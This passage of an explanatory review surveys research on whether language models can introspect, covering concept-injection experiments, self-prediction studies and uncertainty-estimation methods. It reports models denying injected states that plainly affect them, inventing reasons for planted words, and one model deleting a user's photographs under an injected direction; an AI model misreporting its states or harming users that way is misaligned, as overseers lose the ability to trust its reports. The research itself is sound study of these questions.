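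Song and colleagues also tested how accurate the guesses are. They had four newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, write sentences at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. Some prompts asked for a factual sentence, some for a "crazy" one, and some for neither. Regardless of the actual temperature, all four models nearly always guessed that it was high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one.

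For sentences written at clearly low or high temperatures, the researchers then compared the temperature judgment of the model that had just written each sentence with those of other models that only read it. Neither the writers nor the readers beat chance, and the writers did no better than the readers. This is also evidence against introspection under the looser definition, which requires accurate reports.

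The comparison put the writers at some disadvantage, because they judged the temperature while running at it, while the readers ran at zero. Temperature is also an odd state to ask about because it lies outside the network, so a failure to detect it is weak evidence about the network's access to its activations.

Which definition to use depends on what the self-reports are for. If a separate evaluator can do as well from the same text, a model's self-report gives a developer no extra information. Comșa and Shanahan wanted a concept that applies to existing models without assuming direct access, which many philosophers doubt even people have. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set a stricter standard than either definition. They argue that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient, because the model must also represent its own states as states.

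### Judgments of grammar

A better test uses a state that lies closer to the network's own calculation. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used the probabilities that models give to sentences. They took pairs that differ in one feature, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and measured how strongly model A favors the first sentence:

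$$D_A=\ln P_A(S_1)-\ln P_A(S_2)$$

If the model gives the first sentence ten times the probability of the second, D is about 2.3. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it preferred one answer. If a model can access its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match its own D more closely than they match another model's D.

A model could pass this test without access to its own states, however, simply because it is similar to itself. Two models trained on the same text will favor similar sentences, so each one's stated preferences will partly predict the other's probabilities. The study therefore included near twins, which had the same design but started training from different random values. If a model has privileged access, its stated preferences should predict its own probabilities better than its twin's preferences do.

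Tests of 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters found no evidence that a model reports its own probabilities better than those of a similar model. The correlation between stated preferences and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model, and it was not significantly higher within a model than between twins or members of the same family. It was 0.03 lower between unrelated models. When the analysis adjusted for how similar two models' probabilities were, models' stated preferences matched their own probabilities slightly less well than expected. A second experiment, which asked models to choose the next word in news reports, encyclopedia text, nonsense sentences and random strings of words, produced the same result.

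The models picked the grammatical sentence with high accuracy, so they understood the task. But a model could answer a question about good English from what it has learned about grammar, without using its own probabilities, even if it had access to them. Song and colleagues also allow that larger commercial models, or models trained in self-report, might behave differently.

### Predicting one's own answers

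In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to report on themselves. In a typical question, they asked a model what the second character of its output would be if it were asked to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

Each model trained on 30,000 questions of this kind about its own behavior, and a second model trained on the same facts about the first. Both then predicted the first model's behavior on new sets of tasks. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 49.4% accuracy, compared with 36.6% when Llama predicted GPT-4o's. More training examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's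 accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35%.

The models also learned something about how likely their answers were, although the training examples included only the most likely answer to each question and not its probability. Suppose a model asked for an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A calibrated prediction of the second character gives "a" a 70% chance. On a test with animals, training in self-prediction reduced the average error in Llama's predicted probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points. A different model trained to predict Llama had an error of 21.3 points.

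In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior after this training by training it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these examples involved self-prediction. Afterward, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may do this by simulation, working out "Fuji" in its earlier layers, as it would for the original question, and then extracting the second letter in later ones. This would explain why the models' predictions changed when their behavior did. It would also explain why they failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, since a network can compute one word internally before it answers, but not a whole review.

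Simulation gives the model information that the second model lacked, but this self-knowledge is narrow because the model learns what it would say without learning why. An outsider who can run the model could get the same answer by asking the original question, with a similar amount of computation. It is therefore doubtful that the result meets the stricter definition, although Song, Lederman and colleagues cite it as evidence of privileged access.

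The grammar study suggests another explanation. Llama may predict its own behavior best because it is the most similar model available. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways besides access to Llama's own states, and Binder and colleagues did not test a model nearly identical to Llama. The self-prediction advantage was also not universal. It was under 1 point for GPT-3.5, and GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" (76.5% correct versus 74.5%).

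### Reporting trained-in preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report the reasons for a choice. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each of whom faced one kind of decision. "Macbeth", for instance, chose between apartments. For each person, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each feature, such as ceiling height or floor area. The person prefers whichever option has the higher weighted sum:

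$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

Here x is the option's value on a feature and w is that feature's weight. With a weight of 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, Macbeth would prefer high ceilings and small floor areas. The training examples contained only choices, not weights, and the weights were random, so they couldn't be guessed from common sense.

The researchers used a fresh set of choices to estimate the weights that the models actually applied, and asked the models for their weights in separate conversations. The reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the same models without the preference training. After further training on correct reports for half of the imaginary people, the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75.

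The model may be able to give accurate reports without examining its decisions. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to prefer high ceilings may also have trained it to say that it values them. The study also had no second model trained on the same choices, so it can't show that the reports depended on access that others lacked.

Training on correct reports also improved GPT-4o's reports of preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled. For 100 new imaginary people, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. A side effect of the preference training can't fully explain that improvement. But common sense could have helped, since a model's existing preferences probably resemble those that people describe in text.

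### Self-knowledge inferred from choices

Because models can imitate self-reports so well, Ackerman replaced self-reports with a method from research on animals. In his Delegate Game, a model sees a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. The team tries to get as many questions right as possible. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it would get wrong.

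Ackerman compared these decisions with each model's results on the same questions in an earlier test. Because some questions look hard to anyone, he controlled for topic, length and similar features. For models whose output probabilities were available, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many educated people would know the answer. The remaining correlation was significant for many of the 17 models but never exceeded 0.3. When he used the spread of a model's probabilities over the answer options instead of its earlier results, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

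So the decisions probably draw on some internal signal related to confidence, but the models used it poorly. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often than other questions, although they were better than average at the numerical ones. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised its team's score above what the better partner would have scored alone, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. OpenAI's models were generally too reluctant to delegate.

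Anthropic's tracing work found a possible internal signal of whether a model knows an answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a circuit that makes the model decline to answer is active by default, and features that respond to familiar names switch it off. The model normally declines to say what sport an unknown "Michael Batkin" plays, but when researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, it said that he plays chess. The model also makes up answers without any intervention when it recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. The signal therefore affects the model's behavior, but it responds to familiarity, which is only a rough guide to knowledge.

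Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, measures whether a model can predict its own answer. Ackerman told the model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing the answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, the model had to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt has changed, so Ackerman measured this with a neutral version, in which the model was told that its earlier answer had been lost. If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game, it has gained 40 of a possible 80 percentage points, or half of what perfect self-prediction would give. The best models reached about that level.

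A model could also change more answers by picking options at random, choosing implausible ones or becoming more erratic. Ackerman checked for signs of each and could rule out all three on both sets of questions only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. According to *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an earlier report on the same games, GPT-4.1 switched to the option it had ranked second in the original test in 57% of its changed answers on science questions and 71% on factual ones. Choosing at random among the remaining three options would give 33%.

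None of these models had special training for the games, so the results are less likely to reflect a strategy learned for them. The main alternative explanation for the Delegate Game results is that the models relied on signs of difficulty that Ackerman didn't measure, or on knowledge from training about which kinds of question they get wrong. Measuring confidence in the models' activations could help settle this, but he had no access to the activations of most of the models.

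### How people compare

People also explain their behavior without knowing its causes, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, they mentioned qualities of the stockings, and almost all of them denied that the position had mattered. Their explanations, like Claude's account of carrying the 1, were the ones a listener would expect.

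People can misjudge their own memories in a similar way to models. Singh and colleagues cite research in which people seemed to know what they would remember but were relying on cues such as familiarity. Some philosophers hold that people understand their own minds largely by interpreting their own behavior, as they do to understand others. If so, a model that infers its sampling temperature from a sentence it wrote is doing something similar. Comșa and Shanahan use this similarity as part of their case for the looser definition of introspection.

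Human self-reports can be fairly accurate, though. Plunkett and colleagues note that in the most favorable study, the weights people said they gave to features of a choice correlated at about 0.80 with the weights they used, while other studies found lower correlations. The models Plunkett and colleagues tested came close to 0.80, but only after training on correct reports.

Ackerman sees two differences between models and people. People seem to know immediately whether they know a fact, and find this easier than judging whether they can solve a problem, while the models were no better at one judgment than the other. In the Second Chance Game, a person who can imagine their earlier answer should repeat it only when unsure what it was, but the models were more likely to switch answers when they had been unsure. Ackerman had not yet run either game with people, so both claims about people rest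 on intuition.

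## Tests that alter an internal state and ask the model to report it

Researchers can check a model's reports about its internal states by creating those states themselves. If they add a known pattern to the model's activations and leave the prompt unchanged, they know what an accurate report would contain, and the model can't find the answer in the text. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used this method, called concept injection, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025).

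### Concept injection

To build a pattern for "bread", Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, just before it replied. He then subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words. Whatever the prompts have in common cancels out, and the remaining list of numbers, or vector, stands for bread:

$$v_{\text{bread}}=a_{\text{bread}}-\bar a_{\text{other words}}$$

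A second prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. From just before this question until the end of the reply, the software adds the vector to the activations h at that layer, with a strength α:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,v_{\text{bread}}$$

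Control trials use the same text without the vector.

Naming the concept is the less interesting part of the task, because injecting the concept "bread" makes the model more likely to write "bread" whatever the question. But the vector has no obvious connection with the word "yes". Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model first said that it noticed a thought and then named the concept, since a model that had already written about bread for no reason could work out from its own text that something was wrong.

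This rule reflects one of four criteria that Lindsey sets for introspective awareness. The first two, accuracy and grounding, require the report to be true and to depend on the state it describes, which resembles Comșa and Shanahan's definition. The third, internality, requires the state to influence the report from inside the network, without passing through text that the model has already written. The fourth requires the model to represent that it has a certain thought, and not simply turn the thought into words. Lindsey did not demonstrate such a representation directly, but he treats a correct "yes" as indirect evidence of it.

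Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best strength and injected the vector about two thirds of the way through the layers. None of the Claude models in public use reported an injected thought in 100 control trials. If a model reported 20 of 100 injections and gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, all of its reports would be correct, but only 100 of its 180 denials (56%) would be. Researchers can therefore treat a report as good evidence of an injection but learn very little from a denial.

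In some trials the models denied an injection that was plainly affecting them. After an injection of "ocean", Opus 4.1 wrote that it detected no thought and that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Strong injections made the models ramble about the concept or write nonsense. Lindsey also asked the models unrelated questions that they normally answer with "no", and found that injections did not make them say "yes" to everything.

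Lindsey cautions that the ability is unreliable, that he tried only a few prompts, and that injections don't occur in training or ordinary use. When he asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. Models may also invent some of the details they add, such as that a thought feels "overly intense". Lindsey thinks the mechanism could be shallow and specialized, and he makes no claim about subjective experience.

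### How a model detects an injection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in open-weight models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B. Using 500 concepts, they found that detecting an injection and naming its concept depend on largely different processes. Gemma detected injections most often when they were in the middle layers. To test naming alone, the researchers began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, then had the model fill in the concept. Naming kept improving as they moved the injection to later layers, closer to where the network produces a word.

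Macar and colleagues describe detection in two stages. In the layers just after the injection, hundreds of thousands of features, or patterns of activity, each respond to disturbances in a particular direction. These "evidence carriers" reduce the activity of "gate features" in later layers, which normally push the model toward answering "no". Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but they all act on a common set of gates. When the gates' activity is low enough, the model can answer "yes".

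Experiments on the gates support this account. Gemma detected 39.5% of injections, but only 10.1% after the researchers reset the gates to their values from a run without an injection. When they copied the gates' values from a run with an injection into a run without one, the model reported a thought up to 25.1% of the time. The gates therefore matter a great deal, but other parts of the network contribute too.

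Macar and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that means "yes". If so, a vector and its reverse should never both trigger detection. They took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, both directions triggered detection.

The base version of Gemma reported detecting a thought about 40% of the time in both injection and control trials, so its reports did not distinguish the two. To find out which part of post-training changes this, the researchers trained versions of the open model OLMo 3.1 32B in different ways. Unless noted in the table, they started from a version already trained on example answers.

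| Further training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Direct preference optimization | +14 points |
| Direct preference optimization on the base model | +8 points |
| Direct preference optimization with shuffled preferences | +1 point |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers | −14 points |
| Direct preference optimization with reversed preferences | −22 points |

The model could discriminate only if training contrasted preferred answers with rejected ones, and the subject of the examples hardly mattered. Nakkiran and colleagues had found that the same method badly damaged the calibration of Mistral 7B. The two results come from different models, but they suggest that reporting injections and giving calibrated probabilities are separate abilities.

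Post-training also seems to keep models from reporting some of what they can detect. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals. At a lower injection strength, this raised the model's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts.

They then trained a single small vector that stays in the network at all times. On 100 concepts absent from its training, this vector raised the detection rate by 75 points, and the rate of both detecting and correctly naming the concept by 55 points, without causing false alarms. Because the vector is the same in every trial, it can't carry information about whether an injection took place. It probably makes the model more likely to report a difference it already registers.

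### Detection that the model's answers deny

In most of these experiments, the vector stays in place while the model answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed it before asking. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first turn of a conversation and asked about it in the second, so the model could detect the injection only through results stored from earlier tokens.

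When the researchers asked the model without giving it any background, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so the answers gave almost no sign that the model had noticed anything. The researchers also applied the network's last step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to the activations of earlier layers. A few layers before the end, the probability of "yes" could come close to 100% after an injection, but the final two or three layers then suppressed it.

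When the prompt included a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states and summarized Lindsey's findings, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. But the effect of the wording was erratic, so a single detection rate is weak evidence of what a model can do. When the question only asked whether some concept seemed salient, meaningless filler text worked better than the document, with an accuracy of 84% where guessing gives 50%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%.

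Injections hardly affected answers to questions with an obvious answer. But on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injections changed the probability of "yes" by up to 26 points. In several conditions, this change was larger than the change on the question about injection. Some of the effect on that question may therefore occur because injections disturb uncertain answers in general.

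A general disturbance can't explain all the results, because a layer near the end also held information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. With the best prompt, this information indicated "programming" almost every time it was injected, and "death" and "truth" in more than 85% of cases, but never "cats" or "bread".

### An anomaly without its content

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its usable replies. It named the right concept in no more than 14% of usable replies at any layer.

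Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a model names the injected concept correctly only when the injection has made that word likely enough for the model to output it. Their main evidence is the models' wrong guesses. A model with partial access to the concept should make related mistakes, such as guessing "cake" for "bread". Instead, 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most frequent wrong guess. Most of the others were common, concrete, pleasant words, whatever the injected concept was. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's findings that people also invent explanations after the fact.

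Another experiment placed the concept in the conversation as the model's earlier reply, for example "Bread." where it would normally have said "Ok." This raised Qwen's rate of correctly naming the concept by up to 18 points and its detection rate by no more than 11, so the two rates can change separately.

Lederman and Mahowald's control questions show that a "yes" can be weak evidence that a model has detected an injection. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say so about itself. At one of the better layers, it reported injections more often than it claimed to feel as though it had hands, but it still made the claim about hands in 29% of replies. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) report in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that yes-or-no tests of smaller models don't separate detection from a general shift toward "yes", which also affects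 answers to questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese.

The mechanism that Macar and colleagues describe could explain why the identity of the injected concept gets lost. If many different evidence carriers act on the same gates, the state of the gates shows that something is unusual but not what. Detection still depends partly on the concept, since Gemma detected 97% of injections of "trees" and none of "monuments".

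When a model names an injected concept, it may also be doing more than saying a word that the injection made more likely. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, injected concepts into six models that accept both images and text. Gemma 3 27B detected the injection and gave the exact concept in 31% of trials when the prompt asked about injected thoughts, but with the same injection it gave the concept in only 3% when the prompt asked for the first word that came to mind. Of the five models that could follow both prompts, only Gemma did better when asked about thoughts.

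However, Gemma often got the source of the concept wrong. It reported seeing the injected concept in a plain gray image in 23% of trials, and in 51% when the injection was twice as strong. When the image showed an unrelated object, the share of trials in which it correctly reported the concept as a thought fell from 35% to 3%. With one rewording of the prompt and no injection, it reported detecting a thought for 93% of the pictures, naming associations such as "temptation" for an apple.

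### Injections and unusual prompts

Singh and colleagues raise a more general objection. They hold that introspection requires both privileged access and a representation of the model's own states as states. Privileged access isn't enough, they argue, because a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size could detect injections reliably without monitoring itself in any richer sense.

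Lindsey's design can't distinguish a model that detects a change to its activations from one that detects only that its state is unusual, because the state is unusual in exactly the trials where the activations were changed. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original task. When they could answer only "injection" or "no injection", they often labelled the obsession prompts as injections. Even with a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, both models failed to distinguish the two kinds of trial. Gemma 3 27B also failed this version.

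An obsession prompt changes a model's activations, so a model that reports something unusual isn't entirely mistaken. Singh and colleagues also accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing what caused them. Their result undermines the narrower claim that these models' reports specifically track interventions on their activations. They had no access to the Claude models that Lindsey tested, but they agree that his experiment meets the first condition, since the text was the same in every trial. His experiment still shows that a hidden change in a network can cause a correct report about that change.

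### Finding the altered words

Some researchers now ask the model where an injection is instead of whether there was one, which removes the bias toward answering "yes". In an early version of this test, *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), researchers injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. It could tell if the injections were in the first few layers but not if they were in late ones, which the researchers call partial introspection.

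In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three models a prompt with ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of the words or at none. The models had to answer immediately with the label of that word or "none". On average, they identified the right word in 44% to 66% of trials with an injection, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten words. They correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials without an injection. These rates are higher than they would be for concepts in general, because the researchers selected the 300 concepts that worked best.

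Zou and colleagues also traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads, the components that read results stored at earlier tokens. One group affects whether the model reports an injection. The other helps select the position. When the researchers redirected these heads to a different word, the model most often named that word.

Zou and colleagues respond to the objection about unusual states by arguing that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection if the report depends on the internal change through an internal process and doesn't directly translate the change into an answer. Part of the disagreement is therefore about the meaning of "introspection". But correctly reporting the position of the change is more specific than reporting a general sense that something is wrong.

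Finding the position of an injection may nevertheless be easy. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected vectors into one of nine sentences while OLMo 3 32B read them. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the sentence from the activations at the point where the model answers. Early in pretraining, the probe was right 98% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11% of the time, which is chance. By the end of base training, the model reached 90%.

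Even in an untrained network with random parameters, the probe was right 37% of the time. The architecture itself carries a trace of the injection forward to later tokens, so the model may only have to learn to read that trace. The result also qualifies Macar and colleagues' finding about base models, because a base model that fails to report whether an injection took place may still be able to identify where it was. Its accuracy fell to 38%, however, when Rubin and colleagues moved the injection from the first layer to the seventh.

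### Predicting and controlling activations

Researchers can also test access to internal states without adding anything to them. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) showed models a series of sentences with labels calculated from the model's own activations. For example, a classifier trained to separate moral from immoral actions turned the activations for each sentence into a 0 or a 1. The models learned to predict the labels of new sentences, which the researchers took as evidence that the models could monitor their own activations.

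Singh and colleagues showed that a model could do this by reading the sentences. If the label follows morality, a model only has to notice that the sentences labelled 1 describe good deeds. The researchers retrained the classifier on randomly shuffled labels, so that it still measured something definite in the activations, but something unrelated to the meaning of the text. The models' accuracy dropped almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

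For another set of labels, based on the main direction in which the activations vary, a probe given only the network's representation of the input words predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in a test where models had to report conflicts between a fact they remembered and a false claim in the prompt. A probe given only two names, such as "Paris" and "Rome", did at least as well as the models. The original results still show that models can learn from examples what a label stands for, but that doesn't require access to their own states.

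Using a method modelled on human neurofeedback, Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations. In human neurofeedback, a person learns to change their brain activity by watching a display of it, such as a circle that grows and shrinks. The models saw labelled examples and then had to imitate one of the labels. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues object in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) that a model can raise its "moral" score simply by writing a kind sentence.

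In their own experiment, published in September 2026, the model had to write the same sentence 50 times. After each attempt, it received a score from 0 to 100 calculated from its activations. Its task was to raise the score without being told what the score measured. For example, some sessions rewarded activations that the probe classified as positive, and others rewarded negative ones. If a model can control its activations, they should move in opposite directions in the two kinds of session.

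Aoki and colleagues found a significant difference in the expected direction in 45 of 120 comparisons across four models. The effects were small, less than half a standard deviation, and varied widely between models and datasets. On sentences about sentiment, the probe's reading became more positive over time even when the scores were random. These results don't prove that the models lack control, since the task gives them very little information. Lindsey got clearer results when he told models to think about aquariums while they wrote an unrelated sentence. Their activations represented aquariums more strongly than when he told them not to think about aquariums, but the prompt named the target.

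### Planted concepts and wrong answers

A state can affect a model's decisions without appearing in its reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected a "pain direction", which separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of similar states, such as sadness. The direction is named after the text used to derive it, and the name doesn't imply that the models felt anything. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials. Yet when it had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials with the pain direction and at most 29% with the sadness direction.

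The information was present in the network, since a linear probe could tell pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy. After a little training, two smaller models learned to report the state perfectly on new tasks. However, a model trained this way can learn to report some signal that merely accompanies the state. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes a way to reduce this risk by changing the state during training so that only reports that follow it are correct.

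A model can notice an injected concept because it doesn't fit the context, but it can't always recognize a wrong answer this way, because wrong answers often fit. A model that has learned a false date may retrieve it in the same way as a true one, with no disturbance to detect. Neither Lindsey nor Macar and colleagues tested whether models that notice injections are also better at recognizing their own mistakes.

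One of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to self-assessment. He made Claude models answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether they had meant to say it. They usually called it an accident. But when he injected the vector for "bread" into the activations preceding the answer, they more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. The models were apparently comparing the answer with what they had been about to say, a check that would not catch a wrong answer the model had meant to give.

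## Estimating uncertainty without asking the model

A model may be unable to detect an error when the wrong answer is the one it had planned to give. An outside program can still look for signs of error by examining the model's output probabilities, comparing several of its answers or reading its activations. None of these methods needs the model to describe its own state.

### Missing knowledge and irreducible uncertainty

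Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty that no further knowledge would remove. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates it with a fair coin toss, where no extra training data would enable a model to make a better prediction than a 50% chance of heads. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more data can reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mainly on English that has to work in a language with little training text.

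Questions with several right answers also create uncertainty that knowledge doesn't remove. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) compares two medical questions. A well-informed model asked which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack should give nearly all the probability to insulin. But several drugs treat type 2 diabetes, so if the model has to name one, it may divide its probability among them.

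If p* is the true distribution of answers and p is the model's, the total uncertainty is the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part:

$$-\sum_k p^*_k\ln p_k=\underbrace{-\sum_k p^*_k\ln p^*_k}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\sum_k p^*_k\ln\frac{p^*_k}{p_k}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Suppose a model gives three answers a probability of one third each. If the task is to name one of the three things a fire needs, and heat, fuel and oxygen are equally common answers, the aleatoric part is ln 3, or about 1.10, and the epistemic part is zero. If only one of the three answers is right, the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is 1.10. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on them alone can show whether the model lacks knowledge or the question has three good answers. Tomov and colleagues proved this for any set of probabilities.

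Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty leads to bad decisions because they call for different responses. A model that lacks knowledge should search for the answer or abstain, but if a question has several right answers, the model can give any of them. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, add a third case, ambiguous questions, where the best response is to ask the user what they meant. A single uncertainty score can't show which response is appropriate.

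### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, the correction that Guo and colleagues applied to overconfident image classifiers, divides every score z by the same number T before applying the softmax:

$$p_k(T)=\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T)}$$

If three answers have scores of 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4% at a temperature of 1, and 63%, 23% and 14% at a temperature of 2. To choose the temperature, a developer tries different values on labelled examples that the network did not train on, and keeps the value with the lowest log loss. This takes few examples because there is only one number to fit.

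Temperature scaling never changes the ranking of the options within a question, so it can't correct a wrong answer. It also moves confidence in the same direction on every question, so a single temperature can't fix a network that is overconfident about law and underconfident about geography.

When a model writes free text, a developer can generate the answer from the original probabilities and use the scaled ones only to estimate confidence, so that T doesn't also act as a sampling temperature.

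### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately on the same task, usually from different random starting values. They average the networks' probabilities to get a prediction. Where the training data settle the answer, the networks tend to agree, and where the data leave it open, they are more likely to differ. If H is the entropy of a distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, then the disagreement among M networks is:

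$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)$$

Here p̄ is the average of the networks' probabilities. Suppose two networks each give two options a 50% chance. The average and each network have an entropy of 0.69, so the disagreement is zero and the uncertainty looks like that of a coin toss. If one network is instead certain of the first option and the other is certain of the second, the average is still 50% for each option, but each network's entropy is zero, so the disagreement is 0.69 and the uncertainty looks like missing knowledge.

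Tomov and colleagues show that this interpretation can be wrong when a question has several right answers. If two answers are right equally often and each of two networks is certain of a different one, the average of their predictions is exactly correct, even though they disagree as much as possible.

Training several large language models just to compare them is too expensive for most purposes, so researchers usually fine-tune several versions of one model or compare existing models from different developers.

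### Semantic entropy

Another way to look for disagreement, which takes less computation, is to ask one model the same question several times. As with output probabilities, though, a single answer can be split across different wordings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, addressed this by grouping the answers by meaning. Their program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.

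In its simplest form, semantic entropy depends only on the share of answers in each group c:

$$SE=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

If seven of ten answers mean one thing and three mean another, the entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). It is zero if all ten answers mean the same thing and 2.30 nats if each means something different.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 for P(True). The full method weights the groups by the model's output probabilities, but the simple count worked about as well and needs only the text.

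For longer texts, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and divided the biographies into 150 factual claims. A model then wrote questions that each claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Variation in meaning among the answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

The grouping can go wrong. When a model was asked for the launch date of a television service, it sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The program put these answers in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain, although the answers were consistent.

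A more serious problem is that semantic entropy is zero when a model gives the same answer ten times, even if the answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary errors, which vary from one attempt to the next. For example, a model asked which protein a cancer drug targets sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. But a model that has learned a common misconception from its training text may repeat it every time.

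*Position* (2026) argues that these methods measure only whether a model's answers agree, and give a false sense of safety when the model is consistently wrong. This is true of individual answers, but agreement was still a useful guide to correctness in Farquhar and colleagues' tests, which used older models, including Llama 2. Ma and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can concentrate a model's probability on one answer. Consistent errors may therefore be more common in newer models.

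Comparing different models can catch some of these errors, because models from different developers may not share them. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined the 5% of answers for which one model's own samples showed the least uncertainty. Within this group, models still disagreed significantly more on wrong answers than on right ones. But this comparison will also miss a misconception that all the models learned.

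### Questions with several right answers

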